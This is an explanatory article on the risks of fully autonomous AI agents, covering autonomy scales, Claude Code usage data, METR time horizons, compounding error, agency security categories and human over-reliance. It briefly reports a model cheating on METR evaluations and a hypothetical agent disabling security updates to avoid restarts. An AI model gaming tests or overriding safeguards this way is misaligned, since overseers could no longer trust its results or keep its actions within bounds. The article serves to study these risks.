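# Risks of fully autonomous AI systems: over-reliance, security exposure and limited transparency

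## What is a fully autonomous AI system?

A fully autonomous AI system is software that pursues a goal without anyone approving or checking its individual actions before they take effect. Most systems that come close to this are AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, to plan and take actions through tools. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent runs code, sends messages, edits records or moves money itself. Companies began marketing agents heavily at the end of 2024, and programmers were the first to adopt them. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions counted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the AI developer Anthropic.

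Analysts raise three main concerns about such systems. People and organisations come to depend on decisions they no longer check. Outsiders can hijack agents, and agents can intrude on other systems. Investigators also find it hard to establish what an agent did and why.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that companies use it for anything from a single prompt and response to a customer support system with many steps. They define an agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in an environment that is not fully predictable. Anthropic defines it as any AI system with tools that let it act, which is broader but easier to apply to millions of records.

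### How an agent works

A retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests, such as one from a customer who writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The developer has given the model written instructions, which state the refund policy and the goal of settling the complaint, and a list of tools for looking up orders, viewing photos, issuing refunds and sending emails. Each tool is listed with its name and the details it needs.

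The model processes all of this and produces a short text that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the order lookup and the customer's order number. An ordinary program around the model, often called a scaffold, recognises that text as a tool call, runs the lookup in the shop's database and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows that the order is nine days old and cost £38. With this in its input, the model selects the photo tool, then the refund tool, then the email tool. The cycle ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

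The model chose each step in that sequence after the result of the previous one came back, so the shop cannot list in advance every path the agent might take. Only the surrounding program connects directly to the payment system, so the developer can put a check, such as a manager's approval button, between the model's choice and the payment.

### Ability, permission and supervision

People discussing autonomy often conflate what a system can do alone, what its owner permits it to do alone, and whether anyone is watching. On the refund desk, each of these can change separately. The agent may be able to settle nearly every complaint correctly without help, but the shop may still let it pay out only up to £50 and send larger claims to a manager. Someone may or may not be watching a live feed of its actions. A new model can raise the agent's ability overnight without changing the £50 limit, and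 the shop can reassign the person watching the feed without changing the model or the limit.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the tools available. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Anthropic treats a deployment's autonomy as the joint result of the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user oversees it. This seems closer to how the products work, since users regularly change the settings that developers choose.

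Supervision is usually described as having a human in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody does either, though someone may read the log later. In one day, the refund agent could have a human in the loop for claims above £50, on the loop for smaller claims during office hours, and out of the loop for smaller claims at night. It is fully autonomous for every small claim, day or night, because the money has gone before anyone watching could react. Adding a second AI model to vet the payments would not change that, since the second model is not a person.

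### Two scales of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much a model's output, rather than human-written code, determines what the program does. The last column below shows how their five levels apply to the refund desk.

| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls | On the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on program flow | Everything | Nothing | Summarises the complaint for a clerk |
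| Router | Determines basic program flow | How functions work | When they run | Sorts complaints into "damaged" and "late", each with a fixed procedure |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | What functions run | How they run | Fills in the order number and amount for a refund |
| Multi-step agent | Controls repetition and whether to continue | What functions exist | Which to run, when and how | Handles the complaint from start to finish with four tools |
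| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | Nothing | Everything | Writes and runs its own script to process refunds |

They use the scale to argue that nobody should build the top level, because the risk to people grows as they give up more control. Their definition of that level is slightly inconsistent, though. The scale requires only that the model create and run new code. Elsewhere in the paper, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", which is a much stricter requirement. A coding agent in a sealed test environment meets the first definition but arguably not the second.

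Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over the work directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it meets a problem it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who has an activity log but can influence the agent only through an emergency off-switch.

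The two scales can rate the same system differently. An ordinary coding agent writes and runs new code, so it belongs at the top of the scale by Mitchell and colleagues, where the system controls everything. But its user may have to approve every command, which makes the user an approver at most on the scale by Feng and colleagues. The refund agent, by contrast, has four fixed tools, so it stays one step below the top of the first scale. But it reaches the top of the second if the shop leaves it running overnight and staff can do nothing except switch it off.

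Both classifications are correct, because they measure different things. The first measures the range of actions a system could take, which no list of permitted functions can fully cover once a model can write code. The second measures whether a person reviews a choice before it takes effect, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "autonomous". Under the second, however, Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so a system can have an approver and still have no human involved.

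Their proposed test also fits poorly with their definition, which concerns how much involvement the developer built in. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and rates it level 5 if it passes a chosen threshold. If it fails, the evaluator adds help in stages, starting with simple approvals, until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on its ability.

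### How much autonomy people grant in practice

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. A user types a request, and the agent works until it finishes, stops to ask a question or the user interrupts. Anthropic calls this period a turn, and its February 2026 study found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling to about 42 minutes.

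Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. If better models alone had caused the rise, turn length should have jumped at each launch, so Anthropic also credits growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It suggests that turns later became shorter because the user base doubled and people returned from the holidays, switching from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Turn length is only a rough proxy for how much users hand over, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn even when the user has handed over just as much.

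Settings show more directly how much users permit an agent to do. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the agent, ready to step in. In the terms above, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

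That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak support for it. Users who have switched off the prompts can only intervene by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if users paid no more attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had enough to continue by themselves. Even among experienced users, about nine in ten turns ran without interruption, and the data don't show whether users were following those turns closely.

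Claude Code is one product, so Anthropic also used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface, on which other companies build their own agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, a looser standard than approval, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds on the human involvement that Anthropic could see, since manual checks showed that the classifier sometimes found a human where there was none. They don't count customers who may review an agent's output later, out of Anthropic's sight.

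No later study repeats these measurements exactly, but several are relevant. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Subject experts delegated more per prompt than novices (12 actions compared with 5). The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably misses some of the most autonomous runs.

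In a separate pilot, Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers analyse conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them. It also found that in over half, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

The largest change since February is in Claude Code's default. It originally required a person to approve each action unless the user chose otherwise. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and users approved 97% of the prompts they did get. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans defaulted to "auto mode", in which a separate classifier, rather than the user, allows or blocks each action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty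 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

A Claude Code session with default settings is therefore fully autonomous for most of what it does, in the sense that no person checks an action before it takes effect. It would still fall short of level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale because the user can interrupt and redirect it.

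### How long a task agents can complete alone

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

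P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the agent may finish in far less time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5 but warns against comparing it directly with the 42-minute turns in Claude Code. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences. The horizon requires success only half the time, which is a low standard for many jobs, such as handling refunds.

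By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure new models. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR considered this the upper end of what it could measure, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated in some runs. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also omits some releases.

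METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also harder to measure, and it introduces much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

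Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The horizon's doubling time is more reliable than any single estimate of the horizon in hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

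Figures from real work are lower than those from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, as of October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two to four hours or a little less, well below the benchmark results, though they are the company's own estimates and cover a different mix of tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

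The gap matters for the claim in Anthropic's February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The METR comparison is poor evidence for this. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff, whose success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But any overhang probably varies a lot with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, and at 25% of those that involved writing the code to serve a model to its users.

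## Why would risk rise as people give up control?

Risk seems bound to rise as people step back, because an agent's mistakes take effect when nobody checks its actions. It is less clear that every kind of risk rises, or that autonomy is the main cause. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risk rises with autonomy in their 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents.

They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and what good or harm they cause, from sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped these statements under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they considered what happens as a system moves up their five-level scale. At the top level, a model writes and runs its own code.

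They describe three patterns. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, since a language model can write something fluent but false whether it is summarising a complaint or deciding how to resolve it. Other risks grow as the system gains autonomy, including breaches of privacy, safety and security. For some values, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For example, a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance, which helps its user but may put an employee out of work.

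By the paper's labels, risk rises with autonomy on nine of the values. On the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), more autonomy can bring both benefits and risks. The labels are rough, though. The paper marks humanlikeness as a growing risk but explains only that systems at every level of autonomy pose that risk.

Many risks start in the model and grow with its autonomy. Suppose the model on the refund desk misreads a photo and mistakes a £38 kettle for a £380 coffee machine. If it only summarises complaints, a clerk reads the summary and may well notice the error. If it fills in the refund form, it enters the wrong amount. If it handles the whole complaint, it also pays that amount and emails the customer to confirm. If it writes its own script to process refunds, a mistake in the script could affect every claim that day.

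### How misplaced trust feeds the other risks

Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about safety risks, because these include loss of life and because unsafe behaviour can lead to privacy and security failures. Misplaced trust makes all of these risks worse. They argue that people are more likely to trust a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. A user who trusts an agent may give it a contact list, a calendar and a payment card, and has less reason to check what it does with them.

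Actions that are harmless separately can combine to do damage. An agent that clicks through ordinary screens looks like its user to other software, so it can delete files or spend money without setting off a warning. Someone who hijacks the agent can steal confidential information, use it to damage the user's finances or reputation, and identify more people to attack. This has been called a snowball effect.

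The causal chain is plausible, but it is based on reasoning rather than measurement. It also depends heavily on the claim that trust reduces checking. If users kept checking a system they had come to trust, they would catch many of the later problems early.

### The arithmetic of compounding error

Mitchell and colleagues warn that errors cascade over many steps, but they don't calculate how fast. A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability e regardless of what happened before, and nobody corrects a failure. The probability that every step succeeds is:

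P = (1 − e)^n

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so nearly two in three tasks of that length contain at least one error.

If a reviewer checks every step and corrects a share c of the errors, the error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − c).

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Remaining error rate per step | Chance of no errors in 100 steps | Chance of no errors in 1,000 steps |
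|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

How much risk people add by giving up control depends on how well they were using it. A reviewer who catches nine in ten errors makes a large difference over 100 steps, though a task ten times as long brings the chance of finishing without an uncaught error back down to 37%. A reviewer who catches only one in ten hardly helps, and removing one who approved everything unread adds almost no risk.

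Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern in METR's early data on time horizons. He measured tasks by the minutes a person would need, not by steps, and found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. An agent that completes 70-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about an hour.

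METR's results differ somewhat from this model. If the failure rate were constant, the task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revision of METR's original paper, puts the ratio between a sixth and a quarter. Agents therefore fail on shorter tasks more often than a constant rate would predict.

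### Where the model fails

The model assumes that errors are independent, but some tasks are much harder for an agent than others, so failures cluster on the harder ones. Nguyen and Fithian observed that when METR ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases (cited in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

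If errors cluster in certain tasks, a forecast that assumes a constant error rate will underestimate how often an agent completes longer tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half have a rate of 5%. Over 100 steps, the agent completes about 46% of all its tasks. A single constant rate fitted to that result would predict 21% over 200 steps, but the agent would actually complete 41%, because it still completes most of the easy tasks.

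The same effect makes it hard to tell whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. Zhao quotes Ord's more recent view that failure rates fall as a task goes on, contrary to Ord's earlier hypothesis. But a mix of easy and hard tasks could make the rate appear to fall even if it were constant or rising within each task. Zhao tried to distinguish these explanations by checking how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the answer depended on the source of the human task times.

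The compounding formula still describes agents' success rates fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that a curve of this kind fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped once tasks reached a critical length, and strong models were almost perfect until then. This pattern makes it harder to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised, because tests on shorter tasks don't reveal the drop.

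Agents also fail for different reasons as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models and found that poor planning and forgetting became the main causes of failure. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe how forgetting can become a safety problem. When an agent's stored context grows too long, the surrounding software summarises the earlier parts, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Every later step then runs without that instruction, so one omission can cause a series of errors.

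However, the formula does not account for agents correcting some of their own mistakes. When METR's staff compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with runs by a newer one, they noticed that the newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat it. Fixing half of its own errors helps an agent as much as having a reviewer who catches half.

Few errors are likely to be serious. If one error in 100 does real harm, the agent in the example makes at least one error in 63% of its 100-step tasks but a harmful one in only about 1%. Someone who runs a single task may accept that risk, but a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day should expect about 100 harmful errors daily.

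### Speed, irreversible actions and many copies

Besides compounding error, people cite speed as a reason to expect more risk. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so malicious behaviour and false outputs may go unnoticed. If an agent acts every two seconds and the person watching needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and react, the agent takes another 15 actions in that time. Speed therefore weakens supervision on the loop much more than supervision in the loop, where the agent has to wait.

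Reacting late does more harm when an action can't be undone. As Li and colleagues point out, a company can filter a harmful sentence from a chatbot before anyone reads it, but not an email that an agent has already sent. When an action is easy to undo, a check the next morning may work almost as well as approval beforehand, so autonomy should add little risk to editing a draft and a lot to sending a payment. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

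Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of making a certain error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and staff can deal with them. If all the copies share a flaw that the same unusual input triggers, there may be no errors for 99 days and then 1,000 on the next. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder to recover from. Human workers share some weaknesses too, though probably fewer than copies of one model do.

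### Five categories of risk

Overall, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. They sort the security risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with hypothetical examples.

| Category | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments |
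| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can later exploit an out-of-date approval |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful or unexpected way | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | Overloaded agents produce false outputs, which other agents accept as true |
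| Accountability | Nobody can establish which decision caused an outcome | Several agents approve a payment together, and their separate logs hide the source of the error |

These categories overlap. In the purchasing example, other agents trust the compromised agent, which is a structural problem, and its logs look legitimate, which is an accountability problem. The agencies don't estimate how likely any scenario is.

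Only some of the categories depend directly on autonomy. An agent with too much access is a hazard even if someone approves each of its actions, because they may not recognise a malicious request. But a shortcut such as disabling security updates would be fairly easy to stop if the agent had to ask first. Structural failures are also more likely to spread when agents pass work to one another without a person in between.

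### How experts and developers rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

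Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew well. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like rights and democracy.

Assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave three risks the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, and 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

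Over-reliance, which the study combines with unsafe use, ranked only 20th by severity but eighth when experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. This may be partly because specialists rated severity, while all the experts chose their main concerns. The severity scale may also miss slow harms. It covers ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but not loss of skill or dependence on a system. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find security harms easier to picture than gradual social changes.

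The percentages are averages of what risk specialists believe, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. The study also can't establish whether autonomy raises risk, because the experts didn't compare more and less autonomous versions of the same system.

Developers focus on problems closer to their products. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. Each developer discussed the risks that concerned them, ranked five relevant to their product, and mapped the causes and consequences of one their team had tried to reduce.

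Inaccuracy came up most often, in 19 of the 35 interviews. Sixteen developers raised actions that are hard to explain or trace, 14 raised leaks of intellectual property or personal data, and 10 raised attacks on or damage to the tools and data that agents use. Eight worried that agents would break their instructions. Only seven raised compounding errors as a separate risk, although some concerns about inaccuracy also involved errors building up over many turns. One developer wanted the agent to score at least 80%, because below that it would be "actively harming your system".

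When they ranked risks, 14 of the 35 developers considered whether the agent would do its task well and 13 considered whether people would use it. They paid much less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Lee and colleagues conclude that the developers' work gave them few occasions to raise these effects, not that they were unaware of them. All the developers worked for one company and already had experience of reducing risks, so others may be less alert to them. The counts also cover only what developers mentioned in interviews, so they don't measure how often anything went wrong.

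### Is autonomy or access the cause?

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed qualitatively how harm might arise, but did not measure how often it occurs at any level of their scale. Their review therefore can't show how much more harm there is at the top level than one step below. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident strongly supports human checks on nuclear weapons, but it is weak evidence about the risk of automating a refund desk.

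Existing safety tests don't fill the gap. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety and ran 12 models on four of them. They found no evidence that the four ranked the models in a similar order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10. The four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, so a model could genuinely do well on one and badly on another, and no single score can represent an agent's overall safety. The experiment did not test whether risk changes with an agent's degree of autonomy.

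An alternative view is that what an agent can reach, and where people use it, matter more than how much it does alone. The six agencies lean this way on access, writing that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". A small addition to the earlier model shows why. If L is the most that one uncorrected error can cost, the expected loss over n steps is at most:

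n × e × (1 − c) × L

Giving up human review reduces c, while access and setting determine L. Suppose the refund desk handles 1,000 claims a day with no reviewer, makes the wrong decision on 1% of them, and can pay up to £500 per claim. The expected loss is at most £5,000 a day. Lowering the limit to £50 reduces that maximum to £500. The shop could get the same reduction with the £500 limit if a reviewer caught 90% of the errors. However, a low limit also blocks large refunds that customers are owed.

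Mitchell and colleagues don't address this objection directly, but their discussion of security suggests an answer. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code could create breaches its developers did not foresee, so autonomy, in their sense of the word, can expand access.

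This is right if a list of approved functions is the only protection, because an agent that can write new functions is no longer confined to the list. It is less convincing if a system outside the agent enforces the limit. A bank that caps the shop's refunds at £50 will also reject a larger refund from a script the agent wrote. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the risks and benefits of partly autonomous systems also depend on how complex the task is and how people are involved.

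Some researchers support full autonomy because they think it could help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should always keep some control over it.

They also conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that assistiveness increases at every level of autonomy. Agents that write and run code are now in everyday use, so the ability at the top of their scale clearly has some value. Their conclusion is easier to defend under their stricter definition of full autonomy, in which the agent's code goes beyond any limits people have set.

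Developers restrict both autonomy and access. Of the 35 developers in the IBM study, seven had people confirm or revise the agent's actions, eight limited its tools, and 15 fixed some of its actions or responses in advance. Twelve said such measures could make the agent perform worse, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost. These figures don't show which measure prevented the most harm. The six agencies recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and access. If evaluators did this with the same agent on the same tasks, they could measure how much of the risk comes from autonomy and how much from access.

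## How do people and organisations come to depend on automated decisions?

In the expected-loss formula for the refund desk, the share of errors a reviewer catches, c, is constant. In practice, c can fall the longer an agent works well, and eventually the shop may have no employees who could raise it again.

### How dependence builds up

Suppose a clerk starts by checking every refund the agent proposes, and the agent is right 99% of the time. A check pays for itself only if:

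e × c × L > k

Here e is again the agent's error rate, L is now the average cost of an uncaught error and k is the cost of the check. If e is 1%, c is 90% and L is £38, each check saves 34p on average. If a check takes two minutes and the clerk earns £15 an hour, it costs 50p. The clerk is unlikely to do this sum, but she has a queue to clear and 99 checks in 100 find nothing wrong, so she starts to skim.

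Some decline in checking is therefore reasonable. It becomes over-reliance if the agent gets worse and the clerk doesn't check more. At an error rate of 5%, each check would save £1.71, so she should go back to checking every claim, but she can only find out that the rate has risen by checking. If she now checks 20 of the day's 1,000 claims and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, she will see only one more error every five days, even if she catches every error in her sample. She could easily put that down to chance, whereas if she checked every claim she would see ten more errors a day.

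People tend to lose their skills next. The clerk used to compare hundreds of photos a week with the catalogue, but now she rarely opens a photo. Colleagues who joined after the agent was introduced never learned to make the comparison.

Finally, the organisation changes to fit the agent. A shop that once had 20 clerks, each settling 50 claims a day, may keep only two. If it then has to switch the agent off, those two can settle only 100 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 900 a day, even if both clerks are as skilled as before. By then the written procedure may also be out of date, and the shop may have promised customers refunds within an hour.

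Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents set off most of this sequence, because supervising them weakens the abilities that supervision requires. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation and from chatbots. There is also far more evidence on attention and skill than on what happens to staffing and procedures.

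### Automation bias and complacency

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two early problems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, such as approving a £380 refund for a coffee machine after looking at a photo of a kettle, and errors of omission, such as missing a fraudulent claim because the agent did not flag it. Complacency means paying too little attention to a system because one expects it to work, as when a clerk approves the refund without opening the photo.

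In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and instructions did not prevent bias.

The same habits appear among people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts seem most likely to over-rely on AI just outside their own field, such as when a good programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Approval fatigue adds to this over-reliance, because people pay less attention after approving many harmless actions.

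People can also rely on a machine too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to the model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Those physicians would have scored higher if they had deferred to the model more. In other experiments in the review, wrong AI suggestions misled doctors, including some trained in AI literacy. In both situations, the difficulty is telling which answers to trust.

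### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this difficulty gets worse as machines improve. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers saw human operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as they could. The operators kept the tasks the designers had not managed to automate, which were often the hardest. They also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

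Automation makes people worse at both monitoring a system and taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, as well as knowledge of the system's current state, which researchers now call situation awareness. Operators who control a process by hand already have this knowledge, while someone who steps in during an emergency has to work it out first.

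Bainbridge pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the staff, staff who are asked to check its decisions have no good basis for judging when it is wrong. She also argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

The first operators of automated plants had learned their trade by running the plants manually, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. Someone who has lost a skill may notice and may regain it with practice, but someone who never had it would have to learn it from scratch and may not know what to look for. Researchers have to follow experts before and after they start using automation to detect skill loss, and compare beginners with and without its help to detect failure to learn.

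### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

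Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on, so the same 19 doctors, who had 27.6 years of experience on average, worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

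Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. In their study, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

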